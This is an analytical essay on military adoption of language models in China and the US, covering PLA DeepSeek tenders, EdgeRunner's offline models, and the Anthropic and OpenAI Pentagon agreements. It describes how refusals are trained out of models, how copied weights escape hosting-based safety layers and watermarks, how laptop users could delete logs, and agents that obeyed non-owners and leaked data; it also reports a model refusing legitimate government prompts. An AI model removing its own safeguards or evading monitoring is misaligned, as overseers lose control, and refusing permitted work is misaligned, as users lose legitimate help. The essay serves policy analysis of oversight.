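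DataExa, which lists PLA theatre commands and the navy among its clients, launched a military model called Tianji in 2023. According to Haver, DataExa developed it on a platform that included the foreign open models Llama and BLOOM and the Chinese model ChatGLM, and in 2024 the company filed a patent application based on Qwen. DataExa now also offers to integrate DeepSeek, according to the newsletter article *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*. Customers can choose versions with 7 billion to more than 130 billion weights. The 130-billion version seems to need six Huawei chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each, which can fit in a single server.

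### A few dozen notices among millions

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, examines six months of notices on the PLA's procurement platform. Dozens of the notices were explicitly for tools based on DeepSeek's models, and private companies won most of the contracts. In an investigation from the same week, carried by the Taipei Times, Reuters saw a dozen tenders from PLA entities that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that referred to Qwen. Reuters had an early copy of the Jamestown study but could not verify all the tenders cited in it. Adding the two counts would probably count some tenders twice.

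DeepSeek notices are a small share of the platform's total. Cheung and Lau put its output at around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so a few dozen DeepSeek notices are roughly one in 100,000. That comparison is a little unfair, since any army buys far more food and building work than software and may keep its most sensitive purchases off a public website. The notices show that some units wanted DeepSeek and had reached the point of asking for bids, but not how much of the PLA uses it. Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all of the products.

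Suppliers and researchers also have reasons to exaggerate. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. This would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, too little time to read one properly. The system would have to assess more than 200 scenarios a second. A large language model would need a great deal of hardware to write even a sentence about each at that speed, so ordinary simulation software probably did most of the assessment.

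In February 2025, NORINCO unveiled the P60, an autonomous support vehicle that travels at 50 kilometres an hour, and said it was powered by DeepSeek. This claim calls for similar caution, because DeepSeek's R1 model was only a few weeks old. Engineers could have added a DeepSeek model to an existing vehicle in that time, but they could hardly have designed the vehicle around it.

### A cyber range in Anhui

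In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui province, in eastern China, published a notice for a "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System". McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, identify the system as a cyber range, a set of practice networks that trainees can attack and defend without harming real ones. The unit required the range to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and to offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Presumably the model would look for weaknesses in the practice network and exploit them or show a trainee how.

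The phrase "other large models" allows the unit to replace the model whenever someone publishes a better one, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, without buying a new range.

IANS describes a notice dated 10 July for a military cyber range that uses the same two phrases about attack and penetration. The notice may be for a later stage of the Anhui purchase, or another unit may have copied the specification. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

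An AI attacker inside a range can reach only the practice machines. The same model and tools could attack a real network if someone connected them to one, so the range's isolation is the important safeguard. A quorum rule for outside connections would protect real networks from this installation, whichever model it ran.

In a second request, from May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. At 16 bits per weight, the two models together take up 204 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s normally have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to fine-tune the models as well as run them. US export rules forbid the sale of these chips to China, and McFaul and Bresnick do not report whether the laboratory got them. If it did, it would have everything the Possession premise requires.

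Other buyers wanted models for uses closer to operations. In August 2025, one unit asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another notice sought a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, which would connect the model to effectors. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), use these examples to argue for tighter limits on chip sales, but they add that public documents cannot support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

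### Who approves the copies

The notices come from individual units and laboratories buying for their own needs. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gives another example, Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan and has worked with a Chinese firm on a DeepSeek-powered system.

These buyers are following a policy from China's top leadership. Xi Jinping, who heads both the state and the armed forces, told a Politburo meeting in July 2026 that the PLA should make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). But an instruction to use more AI does not settle who may install a particular model, query it or copy it to another machine.

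The PLA can control its suppliers. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Sun, 2026) describes the case of Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company of 266 people with clearance for classified projects. The company had won some of the PLA's largest contracts connected with DeepSeek, and it uses mainly Huawei processors. In February 2026, the procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force found that 100 Trust had submitted false documents in a bid. The department banned the company, its legal representative and its bidding agent from procurement across all branches of the armed forces for a year. The ban applied to future contracts, so servers that 100 Trust had already delivered would go on working.

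Small private suppliers are common in this market. CSET studied 338 of the PLA's AI suppliers and found that nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. Sun argues that they win contracts because anyone can download DeepSeek, so the advantage goes to whichever company can adapt and install it fastest. As a result, engineers at many small companies know how the PLA's versions work, and some may keep copies. Sun also believes that the recent purges, which removed more than 100 senior officers, have weakened the bodies that used to supervise procurement.

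None of these studies reports a central office that licenses each copy of a model, keeps a list of copies or can switch one off. Such an office might exist in secret, but it would have difficulty tracking copies. In a joint report with the Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, which makes it much harder to trace than equipment. The committee was worried about Chinese models in American companies, but a Chinese military auditor would face the same problem.

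The laboratory asked for "DeepSeek-70B", almost certainly meaning the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek published in January 2025. DeepSeek made that model by fine-tuning Llama 3.3, an American model from Meta, on answers from R1.

In its newest notices, the PLA favours models that run entirely on military networks. In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support both Qwen and DeepSeek. A request for comments in May, apparently also in 2026, covered DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax. IANS reports that all four had to work on an internal network without internet access, and that the military planned to use them there to write software and build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).

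The PLA could still apply a quorum rule to an offline model if headquarters hosted one copy for everyone on the internal network. If each unit installs its own copy, its administrators decide whether to apply the rule. The public notices contain signs of both arrangements, but not enough information to tell which is more common.

Published Chinese policy offers little help here. Defence leaders have publicly committed to keeping humans in control of weapons. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA's newspaper can keep its long-standing promise that commanders will stay in charge. In October 2026 the newspaper, PLA Daily, published *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms"), which argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through the organisation, tactics and command that went with them, not through technology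 alone. This is a sensible argument for writing rules, but the essay is not itself a regulation, and a promise of human control could be met by leaving a single person in control.

### The argument inside the PLA

DeepSeek has influential supporters in China's defence establishment. Cheung and Lau list articles in its favour from the aircraft maker AVIC's Chengdu Aircraft Design Research Institute and the PLA's National University of Defence Technology. A senior engineer at AVIC's design institute in Shenyang, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team already used DeepSeek in aeronautical research.

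Supporters mainly argue that DeepSeek needs less computing power than its rivals and runs well on Chinese chips. This would help units that cannot rely on a distant data centre, for example because an enemy is jamming their communications. Researchers at the defence university also expect DeepSeek to combine information from radar, satellites and drones, so that commanders can respond faster in electronic warfare.

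Some of the technical claims are weak. One paper from the university says that DeepSeek's design lets it train with 40 percent less energy than GPT-4-class models. A unit that downloads the finished model does not train it, so this saving would not help the unit. Another paper gives DeepSeek's size as about one-eighth of GPT-4's and concludes that it could run on a drone. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and V3 and R1 each have 671 billion weights, which take up about 335 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. A drone could not carry either model, though it could carry one of the much smaller models that DeepSeek has also released.

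Researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defence Academy consider R1 too large for small autonomous machines and recommend V3 as a more compact choice, although the two models are the same size. Perhaps they had a smaller version in mind, or meant that R1 takes longer because it writes out its reasoning. More seriously, they found that V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes gives unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively, so a commander would want a human check on such a system even if every officer were loyal.

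Defence research institutes that tested the models also reported uneven response times, results they could not always reproduce when the network was under stress, and samples too small to give much confidence. Other analysts worry that enemies could manipulate an open model or that it could leak data. A model fine-tuned on secret documents may repeat parts of them, so anyone who steals the weights might recover some of the secrets.

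The last worry is that officers may come to accept a model's recommendations without being able to follow how it reached them, leaving nobody clearly responsible for a wrongful killing. According to Haver, researchers at the Academy of Military Science warned in February 2024 that if the PLA built ChatGPT-like models into its command systems, the models' limits could have catastrophic consequences. Even DeepSeek's supporters generally want measures that preserve human authority.

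That will be hardest to achieve in machines that lose contact with their commanders. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a 2024 paper from the defence university on shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, where it could support navigation and targeting decisions even with communications cut. Three officers could not give the drone permission to fire while the link was down, so they would have to approve the target before launch, or the drone would have to hold its fire until the link came back.

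### Three proposed safeguards

The paper that makes the energy claim also proposes three layers of security for DeepSeek: federated verification, watermark tracing and multifactor authentication. Cheung and Lau do not explain how these measures would work, but the terms have fairly standard meanings.

Multifactor authentication requires a user to prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a smart card. This makes stolen passwords less useful. One officer can hold both the password and the card, so it is not a quorum rule. The check runs on the server that hosts the model, so a copy of the weights on another machine does not include it.

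Watermark tracing could mean marking the model's text. For each word, the software uses a secret key to pick half of the vocabulary and nudges the model towards it. In a 200-word passage, about 100 words would come from the favoured half by chance. A count of 150 would be seven standard deviations higher, and an investigator with the key could be almost certain that the marked system wrote the passage. But the nudge normally comes from the software around the model, and someone who runs their own copy of the model can leave it out.

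The PLA could instead mark the weights, for example by training each unit's version to give a particular odd answer to a secret question. Copies of the file would carry the mark, so investigators who obtained a leaked copy could ask the question and learn which unit it came from, unless further fine-tuning had erased the mark. Fear of being identified might discourage an officer from leaking the file, but the mark would not stop a leaked copy from running. It would also be missing from the DeepSeek model that anyone can download.

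Federated verification is the vaguest of the three safeguards. "Federated" usually means that several separate organisations or machines share a task, so the proposal may be for several parts of the PLA to check a model, or its output, before others rely on it. If they check only the official model before it goes into service, someone with another copy can ignore their checks. The measure would be much stronger if weapons and command networks rejected any order that lacked approvals from several of these checkers. This is the only version of the three safeguards that could constrain what a copied model does.

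### Buying under orders

The purchases in these records are decentralized but appear to be authorized. A unit that advertises on the PLA's own platform and hires an approved supplier is doing what its leaders have asked. Use would be unauthorized if officers ran a model for a purpose their superiors had forbidden or did not know about. None of the notices describes such use, and officers planning it would be unlikely to advertise for bids.

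The purchases could still make a conspiracy easier. Officers in a unit that has bought its own AI system would not have to find servers and explain why they needed them. The unit would already have servers and technicians who can run a model, and a few extra queries would not attract attention. The officers might also find a version of the model that a supplier had trained on military material and connected to the unit's data.

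On the other hand, an official purchase leaves evidence. The platform records what the unit asked for, the supplier knows what it installed, and other people use the same machines. An officer who downloads DeepSeek at home leaves much less evidence, but has a weaker computer and no access to the unit's data. Larger PLA units also have a political commissar who shares authority with the commander, so a commander who wants to misuse the unit's system would have to persuade or deceive the commissar.

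Good evidence of unauthorized use would be, for example, a disciplinary case against officers who had copied a model off its network, or an audit that found copies nobody could account for. In the clearest misconduct on record, 100 Trust lied to the PLA to win a contract.

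## A US military model that runs on a laptop

US forces want AI models on their own machines for much the same reasons as the PLA units that asked for models on isolated networks. With a cloud service, one data centre can handle many users' requests together, and each user needs only a cheap device. But the service depends on a link to the data centre, and in a war an enemy can jam or cut the link, or destroy the data centre. Even in peacetime, security rules keep classified data off public networks. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, give both reasons for building a language model that runs on a soldier's own computer.

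The distances in the Pacific make the problem worse. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (2026) reports that the Pacific command's headquarters in Hawaii is 9,000 miles from its second-largest data centre. Bala Selvam, chief technical officer of the special operations command there, is working with Amazon on small computing clusters for battalions, to replace ones that serve divisions of 20,000 or more. In Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller*, Scale AI's Dan Tadross expects that an enemy with good jamming equipment would stop troops from radioing even a forward post. A model on a laptop could still help them plan. Moving models from division clusters to battalion clusters, and then to soldiers' laptops, adds machines and administrators that a quorum rule would have to cover.

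### gpt-oss reaches the contractors

Contractors were already building on Llama when OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Both come with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy. The smaller model has 20.9 billion weights, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI quantized most of them to 4.25 bits each, so the file is about 14 gigabytes and the model can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

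CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a notice about a WIRED article, reports that the release of gpt-oss interested the armed forces and their suppliers, who saw a chance to use OpenAI's models offline and adapt them. One of these suppliers was Lilt, a translation company whose military software has to work on air-gapped systems. Some vendors complained to WIRED that gpt-oss lagged behind rival models.

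OpenAI's tests suggest why a translation company might be disappointed. On a general-knowledge test in 14 languages, gpt-oss-20b averaged 75.7% at its highest reasoning setting, against 88.8% for o3, a closed OpenAI model. The gap was wider in Swahili (60.7% against 86.0%) and Yoruba (50.1% against 78.0%). The test measures knowledge, not translation, but a model that struggles to answer questions in Yoruba will probably struggle to translate it too. The gpt-oss models also handle only text, so they need other software to process a photographed document or an intercepted phone call.

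OpenAI's open models may also end up close to weapons. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for software that lets a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. OpenAI partnered with two of the companies the Pentagon chose to compete, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken orders into digital instructions, not operate the swarm or choose targets. MEXC's *OpenAI selected for $100M Pentagon drone swarm competition* adds that OpenAI provided only open-source versions of its models. Those could be gpt-oss, Whisper (the company's older speech-recognition model), or both.

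OpenAI cannot enforce that limited role on models it has given away, so the limit holds only if the contractors build the system as described. Translation also carries risk, because a mistranslated order could send the drones to the wrong place.

### How EdgeRunner trained its model

EdgeRunner AI, a startup founded by military veterans, fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b to make EdgeRunner 20B. The company gathered military documents and websites and used other language models to turn them into 1.6 million training records. One model summarised each document. A second model processed the document in pieces, with the summary for context, and wrote questions and answers about it. A third graded each question-and-answer pair. The company kept the good pairs, automatically rewrote those with small faults, and discarded the rest.

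FitzGerald and colleagues did more than 40 full training runs to find settings that taught the material without damaging the model's general abilities. They also tried adding examples of written-out reasoning, but the scores got worse every time. They explain that they were trying to add knowledge to the model, not to improve its reasoning.

### Twelve comparisons with GPT-5

The company then compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5, OpenAI's leading closed model at the time, on four private tests of military knowledge. A grading model derived from Llama 3.3 marked the responses against reference answers from official doctrine. Both models took every test at low, medium and high reasoning settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. EdgeRunner 20B won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven.

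| Test | Questions | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mainly infantry) | 180 | Tie | Tie | Win |
| Combat medic | 446 | Tie | Tie | Loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | Loss | Win | Win |

EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Achieves GPT-5 Level Performance For Key Military Tasks* claims that these results match GPT-5's, but it relies on ties, which don't prove that two models are equal. The company declared a winner only when the p-value was below 0.05, meaning that two equally good models would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. It called every other result a tie, including the medic test at the medium setting, where EdgeRunner 20B made 32% more errors than GPT-5 (p = 0.082).

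Small tests often end in statistical ties. The company published only relative error rates, so suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-5 gets 14 of the 142 cyber questions wrong and EdgeRunner 20B gets 20 wrong. EdgeRunner 20B has made 43% more errors, but two equally good models would differ by six or more errors about three times in ten, so the result counts as a tie. To show that the models are equal, the company would have to decide how big a difference matters to a soldier and ask enough questions to rule out a difference that big.

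The 5,000-question test was large enough to detect differences of about 5% in the number of errors, and it showed a difference at every setting. GPT-5 did better at the low setting, while EdgeRunner 20B did better at medium and high. If the models were equally good, luck should have produced a winner in fewer than one of the twelve comparisons, but five had a winner. The most likely explanation is that each model is better at some things. EdgeRunner 20B did worst relative to GPT-5 on the medic test at the high setting, where it made about 69% more errors. Because the absolute scores are secret, that could mean a handful of extra mistakes or a great many.

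EdgeRunner AI sells the model and employs all the paper's authors. The company keeps the tests private for national security reasons, although US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. An adapted version of the system that generated the training data also generated three of the four tests, and three Army officers checked the questions. The company removed questions that overlapped with the training set, but a model trained on machine-written questions may still have an advantage on new ones from a similar system. The model's three wins and two losses all came on these three tests. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth test from scratch, but it is too small to show a difference between the models.

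A bigger limitation is that all four tests ask questions with known answers. A model can recite the doctrine on river crossings and still plan a crossing badly. *WARBENCH* (2026) comes closer to testing planning, with 136 scenarios in which a model has to make a tactical decision. Graders score the quality of the decision and whether it breaks legal limits, and they heavily penalize a model that produces only disclaimers. Three of the nine models tested have only about 3 or 4 billion weights, and the researchers also run these at 8 and 4 bits per weight to see how quantization affects their decisions. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics rules, and reports critical gaps.

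GPT-5 is also no longer OpenAI's strongest model. EdgeRunner AI's next study included GPT-5.2, and OpenAI has released stronger models since then. This matters less for the Capability premise than it might seem, because a medic's question about a tourniquet doesn't get harder when a better model comes out. EdgeRunner 20B is good evidence that a model on a laptop can answer many routine military questions about as well as GPT-5, but very weak evidence that it can run an operation.

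### Refusal as a gate that travels with the copy

An offline model has no host to check who is using it, so it would help if the model could do some of the checking. Refusal seems suited to this because it is in the weights, so it comes with every copy of the file and needs no network.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports that EdgeRunner 20B answered 3.0% of 221 questions written by US Army veterans, and 69.5% after its developer altered the weights. The veterans chose realistic questions that they expected models to refuse, so a soldier would meet refusals less often in ordinary use than the first figure suggests.

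The company's marketing further exaggerates how often other models refuse military requests. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) repeats a claim, from a paper co-written by EdgeRunner AI's founder Tyler Saltsman, that agents built on well-known models reject military commands 98% of the time. In the study of refusals, 98.2% is the highest rate among 31 public models, and it comes from a small Amazon model. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5% of the same questions, and DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8%. The study also measured refusals to answer questions, not refusals to carry out commands.

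EdgeRunner AI has a good reason for wanting fewer refusals. Military work is violent, and soldiers have to understand how terrorists operate to defend against them. A soldier who asks a legitimate question in an emergency needs the answer, but a model trained for the general public often cannot tell this soldier from a terrorist. The company wants to go further, and argues for training closed military models from an earlier stage so that they refuse nothing.

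If armies buy models like that, safeguards inside the model become largely unworkable. Developers could try to keep a few refusals for unlawful orders, as Forethought hopes to do with robot soldiers, but the text of a question rarely shows whether the person asking has authority. "How should a platoon clear a large public building?" reads the same whether the building holds hostages or a parliament. The model also cannot verify that three officers have approved a request unless another system checks their signatures, in which case that system is the safeguard.

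People can also get answers to most of the veterans' questions without altering a model. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% of them as released, nearly as many as the altered EdgeRunner 20B.

OpenAI warned that determined attackers could train away gpt-oss's refusals, so it did not rely on them when it decided to release the model. It fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b itself, as an attacker might, and concluded that even this version fell short of its "High" danger level in biology and cyber operations. OpenAI justified the release by arguing that the model could not do enough harm to warrant withholding it, whoever controlled it. This is more honest than relying on refusals, but OpenAI's tests did not cover military planning.

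### From permission to use

At the end of 2025, the US Army still described AI for front-line soldiers as a plan. "There are no algorithms in foxholes – yet," wrote Heininger (2025) in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. EdgeRunner AI had recently signed research agreements with Army and Air Force laboratories, according to its announcement *EdgeRunner Selected for Dual CRADAs*. It was also giving Pentagon users free access to a trial version.

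The company expanded its military work in 2026. In June the Navy authorized its software to handle data up to the SECRET level and listed it in the registry of approved programs for the Navy and Marine Corps, according to EdgeRunner AI's *U.S. Navy Awards EdgeRunner IL6 Authority to Operate*. Defense One also reports agreements with Special Operations Command and the school that trains Army special forces, and work to put the software on warships and submarines. A six-month Space Force contract is for speeding up purchasing.

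An authority to operate permits Navy programs to install the software, but it doesn't show that sailors use it. None of these accounts names a ship or battalion that relies on the model in its daily work, so widespread fielding remains unproven. But obtaining such a model no longer looks very difficult. Intel, whose chips EdgeRunner AI uses, says that customers can install the system in as little as 15 minutes with no machine-learning expertise. Military Embedded Systems' *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system* (2026) describes a rival product on show at a special operations trade fair.

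EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Releases “WarClaw” for Agentic Decision Dominance at the Tactical Edge* introduced an agent that does more than answer questions. It searches databases, interprets intelligence reports and works in programs such as Excel and Outlook, on a laptop without an internet connection. This gives the model limited access to the outside world through the user's files and accounts. WarClaw is a hardened version of OpenClaw, a popular agent framework. Defense One cites a March 2026 study in which OpenClaw agents using models other than EdgeRunner's obeyed people other than their owners and disclosed sensitive information. EdgeRunner AI's announcement includes no test results showing that the hardening fixed these problems.

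Saltsman told Defense One that the company's agents cannot freely choose a strategy without the operator's permission, and that their work can be audited. The permission step could catch a software mistake, but it does not stop a dishonest operator, because the operator is the one who gives permission.

### Logs and logins

In August 2026, the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center and EdgeRunner AI announced EdgeRunner-Camo, the Army's newest laptop model. They had fine-tuned it on Army data that included soldiers' conversations with CamoGPT, the centre's online chatbot. The data included 1.4 million conversations containing 17.7 million messages, according to 商傳媒's *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026), a Taiwanese news story. The team removed personal information and questions unrelated to military work. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*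 reports up to 37% fewer errors on six new Army tests, so 37% is the best of the six results.

An investigator with access to the CamoGPT records could look for an officer who had been asking strange questions. With EdgeRunner-Camo on an air-gapped laptop, the records stay on the laptop unless somebody collects them. EdgeRunner's software has logging and export features, which are useful if the unit's administrators control the machine and read the logs, but public accounts of the product do not explain who does this or how often. A user with full control of a laptop could delete the logs, or run the original gpt-oss in other software that keeps none.

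Even well-funded military networks can get basic access controls and logging wrong. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's new battlefield platform, and EdgeRunner AI is among the companies working on it. In September 2025 an Army technology official reviewed the prototype built by Anduril, Palantir and others. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," the official wrote in a memo described in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of it. Anduril said the memo was out of date and the problems were already fixed. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

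A quorum rule on data would have been useless on that prototype, because every user could already see everything. The Army has since tightened its checks. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the Army was scanning the code of every application before admitting it, and that during one test its monitoring tools automatically quarantined an application that was behaving oddly. These checks target hacked or faulty software and would not necessarily detect an authorized soldier asking a permitted model for help with something forbidden.

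Joe Welch, who oversees NGC2, told Heininger that the Army also wants to let developers and soldiers fine-tune models at the edge, meaning on equipment near the fighting. A unit could then teach a model about local terrain or a new enemy drone without waiting for a contractor. Fine-tuning could also remove a restriction that headquarters wanted to keep, so headquarters would need to check which version each unit was running.

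Soldiers tend to resist controls that slow them down. An early version of the NGC2 tablet made troops repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the vendors to change it, and soldiers now log in once while other security checks run in the background. Some soldiers still lost their connection to parts of the platform during the exercise at Fort Irwin, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. A rule requiring three officers to sign each sensitive request would be much more trouble than a password, and if the officers were in different places, they couldn't all sign when the connection dropped.

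## How the Pentagon's closed models are gated

Pentagon staff must log in to use GenAI.mil, the department's large AI service, whereas a soldier running a model on a laptop doesn't need anyone's server. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The service already had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026).

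All three models have clearance for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest rating for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The rating limits what data users may enter, so an officer may not paste a secret target file into the service. Users get access by logging in, which one person can do alone. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told every member of the department to log in and use AI every day, so the service is meant to be easy to access.

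A quorum rule would serve little purpose on GenAI.mil at present. People use it for travel forms, contracts, personnel work and logistics, and a task like a travel claim doesn't need approval from three officers. The more serious uses are on classified networks, where the Pentagon and its suppliers have argued much harder about who controls the models.

### Why Claude is missing

Officials originally planned to also put Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, on GenAI.mil. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California details what went wrong. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

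In autumn 2025, during talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its two bans concerning autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. Hegseth replied that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the bans.

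Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label, which Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems.

Anthropic cannot enforce its limits by switching Claude off. Once it hands over the model, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it, or see what the military types. The military version, Claude Gov, includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not do this, and the government's lawyers have backed away from the claim.

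The two bans were therefore only contract terms. Claude is a closed model, yet Anthropic had hardly more oversight of the Pentagon's copy than Meta has of a downloaded Llama. Anthropic's leverage was commercial, because the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude, each new version is a separate model that Anthropic has to supply, and Anthropic could decline to sign a contract. Meta gave up that leverage over each Llama model when it published the weights.

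The government could remove Claude from its own systems quickly. The federal personnel office blocked access immediately after Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, where Claude was part of more systems, gave its offices 180 days to remove it.

The dispute is still in court because Hegseth applied the label under two laws. On 27 August Lin struck it down under one of them and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. She also found the supposed danger hard to reconcile with the government's interest in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to deploy Mythos in April.

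The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld Claude's exclusion under that act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) The vote was 2–1, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged on 20 November that the full court probably would.

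The majority's worry has some basis even though Anthropic has no off-switch, because a model can still refuse a request. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to arrange a fix. Any gate that can stop an unlawful command, including a quorum rule, can also stop a lawful one at a bad moment.

### What OpenAI agreed to

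OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on the day Anthropic's talks collapsed. It accepted "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had resisted, but says that it can enforce its limits better than Anthropic could. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes several clauses and describes these safeguards:

| Safeguard | What OpenAI describes | Kind of control |
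|---|---|---|
| Hosting | The models run only in the cloud, never on devices in the field | Technical gate |
| Training | OpenAI supplies no model with its guardrails off | Technical gate |
| Safety layer | OpenAI runs it and can update its classifiers | Technical gate if it blocks requests, monitoring if it only flags them |
| Excluded uses | Domestic surveillance, and some uses in autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | Contract term |
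| Excluded users | Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a separate agreement | Contract term |
| Cleared staff | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government | Monitoring |
| Termination | OpenAI may end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it | Contract term |

Hosting matters most, because OpenAI's safety layer depends on it. OpenAI's further argument, that a cloud-only service cannot power a fully autonomous weapon because the weapon would need the model on board, is only partly convincing. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told The Verge that much of the work of identifying and tracking a target happens in the cloud anyway. An OpenAI model could do most of that work and leave only the last step to the weapon. The cloud-only rule also covers only what OpenAI supplies under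 this agreement, and gpt-oss can already run without OpenAI hosting it.

The safety layer is harder to judge. A classifier is a small model that checks what goes into or comes out of a larger one. OpenAI says its classifiers will help it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the limits, which sounds like monitoring. Glover describes them as potentially able to block tasks. OpenAI has not published what they look for on classified networks or how often they miss it. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though his company had just lost its place at the Pentagon to OpenAI. Mulligan's general point is fair, since Anthropic's experience shows how little a vendor can check with a contract alone.

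OpenAI keeps full discretion over the safety layer, so it can loosen that layer. A Pentagon official acting alone could not remove it, which is an advantage over an open-weight model running on a laptop. But the agreement does not specify how many people at OpenAI would have to approve a change.

### The small print on weapons

OpenAI tells the public that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the clause it quotes forbids the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control, the clause does not forbid the use.

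Policies can change, but OpenAI says its contract locks in today's rules. The published wording only partly supports that claim. The clause cites a directive dated 25 January 2023 for the duty to test AI before deploying it, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle this.

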